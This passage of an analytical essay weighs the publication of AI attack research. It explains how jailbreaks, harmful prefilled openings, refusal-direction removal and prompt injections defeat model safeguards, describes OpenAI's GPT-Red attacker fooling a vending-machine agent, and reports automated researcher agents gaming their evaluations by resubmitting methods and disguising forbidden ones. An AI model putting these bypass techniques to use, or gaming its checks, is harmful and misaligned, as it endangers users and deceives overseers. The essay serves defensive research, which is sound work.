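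The formula also leaves out time. Immediately after publication, 80% of attackers may have the technique while developers have repaired only 10% of systems, which puts misuse at 0.72. The formula weights every attacker and system equally, although one skilled group with a powerful model could do more damage than thousands of amateurs. It also assumes that a repaired system is safe, when a small variation on the attack may still work.

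### What secrecy costs

Withholding an attack also keeps it from people who would use it for protection. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing AI systems, gives this as the main reason to keep publishing attacks. It argues that if researchers stopped, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated tools. The argument is persuasive when applied to criminal groups that can build their own tools, but less so for the many attackers who depend on tools made by others.

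Smaller developers have the most to lose from secrecy. Few of them could afford to search for jailbreaks on OpenAI's scale, so they depend on what others have found, and the larger companies' rules can prevent researchers from telling them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality agreements in the programmes that pay researchers for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may therefore not be allowed to tell other companies whose models it also works on.

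Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak before the model is repaired is dangerous. They object to secrecy that continues after the repair, because it leaves governments and the public unable to judge how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies respond. Companies also have a legal motive to stay quiet, since a written record of known risks might help people who later sue them for negligence.

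Even very sensitive results can be useful to outsiders. Child-safety experts told the MLCommons group that organisations responding to child sexual exploitation would benefit from knowing how each system performed in that category. The group expects to publish those results once it can give reliable margins of error.

Most of these people don't need the attack itself. A regulator needs to know how often a safeguard fails and how long the repair took, and a customer needs to know which products to avoid. But a small developer that wants to test its own model needs a working tool, or someone willing to run one for it.

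In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane later proposed letting people use an AI model through a controlled service without giving them a copy. A similar arrangement might help with attack tools. Researchers could keep the tool, run it against a developer's model and return the results. They would still have to decide whom to trust, and a small company with no contacts in the field might struggle to qualify.

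## The case for attacks that reveal a cause

A trusted group that runs attack tools for others can limit who holds them, but someone still has to decide whether a new tool is worth building. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Javier Rando (2025) argues that most new jailbreaks are not worth building. He wants researchers to stop publishing variations on known attacks and look for ones that teach them how safeguards fail. Someone who agrees with him can also accept that developers need working attacks and that published tools help criminals, but can still ask what a particular attack teaches.

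### The complaint about variations

Rando compares jailbreak research to the competition for slightly better scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. In the typical paper he describes, researchers take a model that a known method already breaks, alter the method and report a success rate 5% higher. Researchers already know that role-play can jailbreak a model, so he sees little point in another fictional scenario. He thinks the same about showing that a slightly altered attack gets past a patch, because the patch never removed the underlying weakness.

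*Do not write that jailbreak paper* compares jailbreaks to buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for, letting an attacker overwrite neighbouring memory. According to the paper, the original article on exploiting this flaw didn't lead to hundreds of academic papers, each on yet another overflow. The later work that mattered either found a fundamentally new way to exploit such flaws or built defences against them, such as moving a program's memory around so that an attacker can't predict where anything is.

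Rando expects a jailbreak paper at a leading conference to break a model or defence that people claim is robust, and to reveal a weakness that nobody had described before. He also encourages work on new kinds of system, such as agents and models that handle images. The early jailbreak papers met this standard by showing that rewording a request could defeat a refusal, and later that a program could find such wordings automatically. Researchers still test models with GCG, one of those early programs, although others have since published slightly stronger versions.

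Variations on an attack can help developers train classifiers, which need many examples of what to block. Automated attacks can supply those examples. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* makes this point about a method that uses a small open-weight model to write jailbreaks. The jailbreaks achieved 53% of the harmful goals against GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method. But developers can also produce training examples themselves. Anthropic, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, describes training classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from written rules about permitted and restricted content. The need for training data is therefore a better reason to build an automated attack than to publish one.

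Testing variations of an attack also shows how broadly a repair works. Nasr and colleagues, for example, had to adapt their attacks to expose weaknesses in defences that had done well in standard tests. Rando's criteria allow such work because the developers had claimed that their defences worked.

Some colleagues told Rando that even minor papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather those people worked on more promising problems. Others pointed out that deployed systems have become harder to break. He thinks this is mostly because the systems are closed and have many components, which protects users but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether understanding of the problem has improved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade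 of work brought slow progress even on "toy" problems, such as resisting small alterations to an input. They consider the problems language models raise less clearly defined and harder to solve.

### Three depths of explanation

An explanation of a failure can cover a single prompt, a class of prompts, or the root cause, which is a property of the model's training or design.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied a failure that illustrates all three depths. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, refuses to explain how to break into a house. But if someone who controls the software makes the model's answer begin as though it had already agreed, the model often goes on to give the instructions.

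A single attack prompt shows only that one particular opening gets one particular request through. A developer could block that combination, but an attacker could get past the patch by changing a few words.

Qi and colleagues tried 330 harmful requests and found that the failure was much wider. When they supplied the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. At the level of this class of prompts, the explanation is that many harmful openings work. A company that hosts a model could stop letting customers write the start of an answer. That would block the whole class on its own service, but not on downloaded copies, and attackers could still get a harmful opening in some other way.

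Finding the root cause requires explaining why the opening of a model's answer matters so much. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes how the model starts its answers and has little effect on what follows. Unlike the shallower explanations, this one leads to predictions about other attacks. Attacks that look unrelated should also work by changing the opening, and training that reaches deeper into the answer should weaken all of them. If those predictions fail, the supposed root cause only describes one class of attacks.

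### Safety training that mostly shapes the first words

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when they made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Starting with a refusal was almost enough to make this version behave like the safety-trained one. They also compared the two versions' predictions token by token over a set of harmful answers and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens.

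A line of arithmetic shows why this is dangerous:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening)

Safety training can reduce the result to zero by reducing the first factor to zero, even if the second is still 1. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests. But an attacker who supplies the opening raises the first factor to 1, so the result also becomes 1.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. When developers instead train a model by scoring its own answers, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so it has few chances to learn to recover from one.

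The same property helps explain several other attacks. GCG usually searches for text that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. Sampling many answers with unusual settings works because one of them will eventually start without a refusal. Retraining a model on harmful examples changes the first few tokens of its answers the most. Qi and colleagues saw the rate of harmful answers rise from 1.5% to 87.9% after six small updates.

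To test the explanation, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. Attacks succeeded much less often afterwards:

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
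| GCG, on two sets of requests | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling, on two sets of requests | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The new examples resembled only the attack that supplies a harmful opening, so the lower success rates of GCG and repeated sampling are the best evidence that these attacks share a cause. GCG still succeeded nearly one time in five, so the opening probably isn't the whole explanation. The repair made the model only slightly less useful. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the repaired model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the repair.

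The repaired model remained vulnerable to retraining on harmful examples, so Qi and colleagues designed a separate repair. It limits how much retraining can change the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, and it cut the rate of harmful answers after such an attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. A company that retrains models for its customers could use this method, but it wouldn't stop someone with a downloaded copy, who can retrain the model without the limit.

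Later work supports and refines the diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied staged safety training to three models and measured how strongly each model avoided the tokens of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average avoidance was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training. The models also resisted supplied openings better, as expected from Qi and colleagues' explanation.

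*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models recognise harm well beyond the opening of an answer. When its researchers inserted the markers that normally introduce an assistant's reply partway through a harmful answer, the model's internal activity at those markers clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text. The signal grew stronger as the answer went on, but it hardly showed in the activity for the answer's own words. A model may therefore recognise that it is producing something harmful without acting on it. This suggests a different repair, in which a developer uses the recognition the model already has.

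### Refusal that depends on one internal direction

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of change across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models comply with most harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones too. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

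Changing behaviour both ways shows that the direction influences refusal, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The models also lost little general ability, as scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by no more than 1.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues also found that a string of text produced by GCG suppressed the same direction, which suggests a possible link to that method. They caution that they analysed only one such string on one small model, and that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

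Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that the refusal direction is easy to isolate because refusals are short and formulaic. ("Abliteration" is the usual name for removing this direction.) They trained three small models to give longer refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline to help and explain why. After abliteration, the retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused 92.7% of harmful requests, compared with 20.7% for the ordinary version. For the two Qwen models, the figures were 90.9% against 15.1% and 96.7% against 13.6%.

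Longer refusals lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about one point. Removing the direction from the repaired model lowered the score by nearly five more and left about a tenth of the model's answers incoherent. The attacker bears most of this second loss, because the attack now produces a worse model.

Other researchers trained models to keep refusing when the direction is suppressed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that this training cut attack success on one Llama model from 53% to 10%. Defences designed against harmful retraining did much worse. When an attacker could take the best of 96 removal attempts, the attack succeeded against these defences 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% on a model with no such defence.

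Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a study from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, tested six published defences and a new one of their own on eight models. They multiplied three quantities to score each defence:

score = (1 − harm) × (worst measure of answer quality) × (share of general knowledge kept)

The measures of answer quality were coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests, so a defence can't score well by making a model useless. For example, one of the six published defences tested reduced harmful answers from a small Llama model to almost nothing, but made it refuse 86% of harmless requests. The model scored 0.087 with that defence and 0.376 with none. Each of the six did worse than no defence on at least one model, and two did worse on average. The six didn't include Abu Shairah and colleagues' longer refusals.

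The new defence, INSEP, averaged 0.799, against 0.469 with no defence. It makes harmful and harmless requests look similar along the direction an attacker would try to remove, so the attacker has less to find. Further training preserves the refusals. But Brugere and colleagues didn't test INSEP against attackers who retrain the model or refine their search on the defended version. The omission matters because tests can easily make such safeguards seem more durable than they are, as Qi et al. (2025) warn in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

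Researchers have also revised the diagnosis. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 sets of requests, including unsafe ones, incomplete ones and ones beyond the models' abilities. Each set had its own direction, and most pairs had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Yet strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing details. When the safety direction was suppressed, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

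A single direction can therefore control refusal well but doesn't fully explain how refusal works. *Minionese* (2026), which studies model safety across languages, cites evidence from 2025 that many directions can control refusal and that models recognise harm separately from refusing. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it, which fits the findings of *Any-Depth Alignment*.

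These results suggest that the two proposed causes may have a common origin. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites earlier studies in which safety training left a model's harmful abilities in place and made only small changes that bypassed them. Such a change might show up both in the first words of an answer and along a few internal directions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) addresses both problems at once by training a model to refuse after a harmful opening while randomly suppressing the refusal direction. Without the harmful openings in training, the model resisted GCG less well. Suppressing the direction too often during training made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

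### How a diagnosis helps attackers

Arditi and colleagues turned their discovery into a jailbreak in the same paper. Their method could produce a jailbroken copy of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They acknowledged that it made jailbreaking open-weight models slightly easier, but argued that it didn't substantially change the risk because people could already undo safety training by retraining the model.

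Qi and colleagues' six small updates support that argument. But more people can use the new method because, unlike retraining, it doesn't need a set of harmful example answers. A blog post popularised the method in June 2024, the month the paper appeared, and free programs such as Heretic later automated it. Brugere and colleagues say people can now remove refusal with one click.

Defenders have had to do more work than attackers to use the same knowledge. Most defences against the removal of refusal require a separate round of training for each version of a model, according to *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026). The paper proposes altering a finished model instead, by adding a false signal for the attacker to remove while the real refusal mechanism stays in place. Both approaches protect only copies that people download after the defence is added, so the flaw is near the unpatchable end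 of Carlini's spectrum.

Attackers have also used the revised diagnosis. Brugere and colleagues describe newer methods that remove several directions, and one of these methods defeats a defence that had withstood the original attack.

Qi and colleagues' explanation probably helped attackers less than the discovery of the refusal direction did, because most of the attacks it explains were already public. That discovery led to a new attack. All else being equal, explaining a known attack is safer than publishing a mechanism that suggests a new one.

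Withholding details does less to prevent misuse when a paper reports the cause of a weakness than when it reports a jailbreak. Someone can report that a jailbreak exists and how often it works while keeping the wording private. But a skilled reader who learns that one direction in a model's activations controls refusal knows what to remove.

Publication did have benefits. Longer refusals, INSEP and the decoy method all build on what Arditi and colleagues reported. Arditi and colleagues also argued that policymakers need to know how fragile these safeguards are, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model openly. Brugere and colleagues faced a smaller version of the same choice about whether to publish, since showing which defences fail could help an attacker pick a target. They published because people would otherwise rely on defences that don't work, but released none of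 the models they had attacked or defended.

### Models that don't separate instructions from data

The third possible root cause is the lack of separation between instructions and data that the NCSC blames for prompt injection. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) devised a way to measure how well models keep the two apart in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*

The test set contains 9,160 items, each with a task, some text to work on and a short extra question. In one item, the task is to decide whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, and the extra question is what a group of crows is called. The model should answer the extra question when it appears among the instructions, so the reply should contain the word "murder". The word should be absent when the question appears in the text, because the model should then treat the question as part of the material.

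Among the items in which the model answers the extra question when it's an instruction, the separation score is the share in which the model ignores the question when it's in the text. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions when they are instructions, and answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the text. It has kept instructions and data apart in the other 20, so its score is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Zverev and colleagues report a separate utility score, here 80%, so that a model that ignores every question doesn't look good.

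None of the models tested achieved high separation. Rewording the instructions and retraining the models either didn't improve separation substantially or made the models less useful. The failure also happens without an attacker. In one example, a user asked an email assistant only to summarise some messages. One message asked its recipient for a confirmation, and the assistant sent it, even though its instructions said never to act on requests found in emails.

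This evidence complicates the case for attack tools, because Zverev and colleagues exposed a root cause with harmless questions that would be of little use to a criminal. Studying prompt injection attacks had already helped other researchers propose this cause, but measuring it didn't require a stronger attack.

Zverev and colleagues' diagnosis points to changing the model's design. *ASIDE* (2025) does this by giving the same word a different internal representation depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. An ordinary model represents the word identically in both places, so only the context indicates its role. Developers can add ASIDE to an existing model without repeating the most expensive stage of training. It improved separation scores even without training aimed at safety, which suggests that the shared representation was part of the problem. The model still has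 to learn to treat the two representations differently, however, so ASIDE doesn't guarantee separation the way a properly written query does for a database.

### Training against injections or limiting their effects

Developers can also train a model to resist injections without changing its design. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes SecAlign, a method that trains a model to prefer the user's legitimate instructions to injected ones. Such training can make a model worse at following instructions. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that, largely for this reason, SecAlign and similar methods performed poorly even when nobody was attacking, so it left them out of its comparison. The comparison used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as managing email and booking travel.

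PromptArmor uses a language model to look for injections. With GPT-4.1 in that role, no attacks succeeded, while 54.53% did when the assistant had no defence. But the attacks were of four well-known kinds, so the result doesn't show how PromptArmor would fare against attacks adapted to it. Both training and detection depend on a model telling an injected instruction from a legitimate one, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that the model misjudges.

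CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed on the assumption that some injections will fool the model. It turns the user's request into a short program and tracks the source of each piece of information in it. Rules outside the model then determine what the program may do with information from untrusted sources. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's private files, that instruction isn't part of the program. The rules can also stop the assistant from sending files to an address that came from the page.

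This protection doesn't depend on recognising the injection, so rewording the attack gains the attacker little. But it leaves the root cause in place, because the model still can't reliably tell instructions from data. The developer has repaired the design of the surrounding system so that this confusion can no longer lead to certain actions. An injection could still distort the wording of a summary, since that doesn't require a forbidden action.

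A system limited in this way completes fewer tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, notes that system-level defences need a clear specification of the assistant's task. This is easy to write for a request to pay a named supplier a stated amount, but much harder for a request to read the morning's email and deal with any requests in it, because the user has told the assistant to take instructions from material that CaMeL treats as untrusted. The system then has to ask the user to approve each action or leave some of the work undone.

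## Whether attacking a model produces a lasting repair

Rules outside a model can limit the damage from an injection, but an assistant that handles email from strangers still depends on the model's judgement. Developers therefore also use adversarial training to make the model itself more resistant. This training has usually had too few attacks to draw on. A model trained on a fixed collection can learn to resist those attacks and still fail against new ones.

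In July 2026, OpenAI described a way to keep producing new attacks. It had trained a language model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, and then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) calls this the largest documented safety training run. It took about as much computing as the equivalent stage of training for OpenAI's recent commercial models. If attacks can produce lasting repairs, a developer with this much computing and full control of its own model should be able to show it.

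### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI calls a prompt injection indirect when it is hidden in a web page or other outside material. In a direct injection, the user writes the hostile instruction to try to override the instructions of the company that runs the service. For example, a user might try to extract a PIN that the company has told the model to keep secret.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training favours whatever scored well. Several defender models trained alongside it. For an indirect injection, a round went roughly like this:

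1. The training system gave a defender an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and gave GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
2. GPT-Red wrote a hostile instruction for one place in the material the defender would read. It could try drafts on the defender and see the results before submitting a final version.
3. Automated checks threw out attacks that a real outsider couldn't have carried out, and these scored nothing.
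4. The defender carried on with its task and met the attack along the way.
5. GPT-Red scored if it achieved its goal. The defender scored if it resisted and also finished the task.
6. The system adjusted both models according to their scores.

The defender had to finish its task because it could otherwise have won every round by doing nothing. Scoring the attacker was harder. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program would record as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this, so some of the failures they found were flaws in the scoring rather than the defender.

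Training against many defenders made the attacks more varied. With only one opponent, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. In an early experiment with nine defenders, it learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses, and an attack that beat one didn't always work on the other eight.

Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to test whether the attacker needed to learn. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out drafts, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most resistant in the end on tests not used in their training. This is the best evidence that a stronger attack tool leads to a better repair, because the experiment varied little besides the attacker.

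### How strong the attacker is

OpenAI tested the finished GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest in which people had tried to attack AI agents with indirect injections. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Part of that lead probably came from practising on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks first, and much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. With the same access, GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds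 of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't come up with.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers over a messaging service. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

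The attack disguised a message as one from a trusted administrator. A better-trained model might have doubted the message, but the operator could also have required proof of identity before allowing price changes. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still in testing when it published the result. The vending-machine test is good evidence that GPT-Red can attack a system it has practised on only in simulation, but it doesn't yet show that the flaws were repaired.

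### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI tested the repaired model in several ways, some much closer to the training than others:

| Attacks used in the test | Result for GPT-5.6 | How new the attacks were |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded against Sol | From the attacker used in training |
| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | Under 10% succeeded against Sol, compared with over 95% on GPT-5.1 | A type that an early GPT-Red had found |
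| GPT-Red's new attacks on the contest scenarios | Under 4% succeeded | Same attacker, scenarios kept out of training |
| Human attacks from the contest | None succeeded | Different attackers, but old attacks |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, plus sets of tasks kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% | Attacks or tasks the model hadn't trained on |

OpenAI also reports that Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier on its hardest benchmark for direct injections.

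The best results come from the tests most similar to the training. Sol's failure rate of 0.05% mainly shows that it learned to resist GPT-Red. Five of the paper's six benchmarks for direct injections consist of attacks from GPT-Red or the project's other attackers. The sixth uses attacks that people wrote in an online game.

The results in the last row are more informative. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also left coding agents out of this training. GPT-5.6 still resisted most of the test attacks, so the training protected it against more than the attacks it contained. But a large share succeeded, even allowing for scoring errors that prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Wallace and colleagues describe the problem as far from solved.

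Adversarial training also leaves the root cause in place, since GPT-5.6 still receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Attacks that imitate a model's reasoning exploit this directly, because the model can mistake text it reads for its own earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 has become much better at spotting such text, so the training is broader than a patch, but it's a weaker kind of protection than a design in which the mistake can't lead to a harmful action.

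Even a low failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time, and at 4%, 50 attempts would do so about 87% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and a company may notice someone who keeps trying. OpenAI also ran the contest scenarios without the protections that surround the model in its products, so the contest's success rates should be higher than a real attacker's.

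The tests may be too easy in other respects. GPT-Red could alter only one piece of outside material in each task, or a small set of files, whereas a real attacker might control several web pages that appear to confirm one another. OpenAI also ran all of these tests itself, and the outside red teaming described in its GPT-5.6 system card concentrated on jailbreaks. Attackers who adapt their methods have broken many published defences on retesting, so a more demanding test would give skilled outsiders time to develop new injections for GPT-5.6.

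GPT-Red also can't account for the whole improvement since GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's system card, the score on its test of known injections had already risen from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.568 for GPT-5.2 and 0.697 for GPT-5.4 before the finished GPT-Red existed. OpenAI had used earlier attacker models in training its commercial models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. Some of the early progress probably came from these attackers and some from other changes between releases.

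The steady rise also suggests that making a repair last is closer to regular maintenance than to a single fix. OpenAI included fresh attacks in the training of one model after another, and each release resisted injections better than the last. The company therefore needs a working attack tool for as long as it keeps releasing models.

### Why resistance to injections didn't extend to jailbreaks

GPT-5.6 did not noticeably improve against jailbreaks, although it should have if attack training made a model more resistant in general. Tested without its surrounding safeguards, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI regards this test as a rough guide because it is still revising it, but the contrast with the model's improvement against injections is large.

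One reason is that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks that build up over a long conversation. OpenAI plans to expand training in all three areas. That may help, but jailbreaks are probably also harder to train against because they are harder to score. A program can often check whether a model revealed a PIN or ran a forbidden command, while scoring a jailbreak requires another model to judge how much real help an answer gives someone with harmful aims.

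The correct response to a jailbreak is also less clear than the correct response to an injection. When a model meets an injection, it should ignore the hostile instruction and finish the task. A jailbreak may resemble a legitimate question, so a model that learns to refuse it may refuse the legitimate question too. Correcting that side effect can undo a little of the earlier repair. In OpenAI's biology tests, the share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for Sol, but the score for safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

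OpenAI's classifiers stop many jailbreaks that the model itself doesn't resist, but UK AISI still got past them in every round of its testing. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from Sol. They may have meant one of UK AISI's findings, so their report isn't necessarily evidence of a new failure after release. The figures for GPT-Red's injections don't measure how well Sol resists that kind of jailbreak.

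### The decision to keep GPT-Red private

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases because GPT-Red was deliberately trained to have harmful abilities. The company wants to keep these away from attackers while using the results to protect its own products. This reason is sound, since releasing GPT-Red would give criminal groups a tool that few of them could pay to train themselves.

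But outsiders can't check OpenAI's results while the company keeps GPT-Red private. Wallace and colleagues published an outline of the training method and some sample attacks, so other researchers can examine the design but can't repeat the tests or find out what GPT-Red misses. OpenAI could let an institute such as UK AISI, which already has privileged access to OpenAI's safeguards, run GPT-Red and report the results.

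Other developers can't use GPT-Red to repair their own models, although those models may share the same weaknesses. Keeping GPT-Red secret doesn't reliably prevent attackers from discovering these weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another research group independently discovered the attack that imitates a model's reasoning. A developer whose model is vulnerable to that attack would benefit from OpenAI's tests whether or not GPT-Red leaks.

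Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to routinely share data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them, much as carmakers might share data on self-driving car crashes. They don't discuss GPT-Red, but OpenAI could do the same with injections by giving other developers a collection of GPT-Red's attacks. This would probably help them less than the tool itself would, because GPT-Red adapts its attacks to the model it is attacking.

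OpenAI could instead keep the tool and run it against other companies' models, as it did with Andon Labs's vending-machine agent. A direct competitor would have more reason than Andon Labs to hesitate, because OpenAI would learn where the competitor's model was weak. An independent organisation could run the tests for everyone, but criminals would have a strong motive to steal the tool from it.

### Finding failures or fixing them

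OpenAI presents finding failures as the bottleneck. Human red teaming is slow, and people can't write enough varied attacks to train a large model. GPT-Red speeds up the search for failures. Whether finding more failures leads to more repairs depends on how quickly developers can fix the ones they already know about.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied that second part. They gave AI agents ten known failures to repair, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. Each method had about half an hour of training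 on a single processor.

Each failure had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which rewards progress on every test. With two tests, closing 50% of one gap and 2% of the other gives a geometric mean of 10%, although the ordinary average is 26%. If a model makes no progress on any one test, its overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

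The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures beat the untreated model on an additional test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the repairs were often partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of cheap trial and error than for the agents having better ideas. At the quoted rate of $4 an hour per agent, five agents running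 for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors used for training.

Diagnosis also helped with these repairs. The agents working on jailbreaks combined safety training with changes to the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had found.

Finding a fix may no longer be the slowest step for failures that researchers can already measure, but the agents can't work on failures that nobody has found. They also need good tests, which in security consist largely of attacks. The jailbreak tests used three kinds of attack, including role-play and strings of text designed to defeat a refusal. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model on only one test, the gains didn't carry over to others. A developer that wants to automate repairs therefore needs varied attacks, which a tool like GPT-Red could provide for injections.

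Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its usual safety training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used this same audit to choose its best method, so the score may overstate how well the repair would work outside the audit.

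An automated researcher may also learn to pass the test without fixing the model. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden method to get it past a reviewer. None of the cheating attempts was reported as a repair, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

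*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could contain serious mistakes even without any cheating. Much safety research involves judgements that are hard to check, so the work could look convincing while neither people nor other AI systems notice its mistakes. A developer might then release a model, mistakenly believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures with established tests. They didn't check whether their repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer that adopted one would have to run the attacks again on each new version of its model.

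## How much attack tools add to what attackers already have

Developers who rerun their attacks on every new model need tools that stay in use for years, and many of those tools are public. The harm a tool does depends on its uplift, which is what it lets an attacker do that other available tools don't. Someone who wants a phishing email gains little from a jailbreak of the best model if a free model will already write the email.

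### Uplift as a subtraction

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define uplift by comparing a strong, well-guarded model with a weak one that answers harmful requests:

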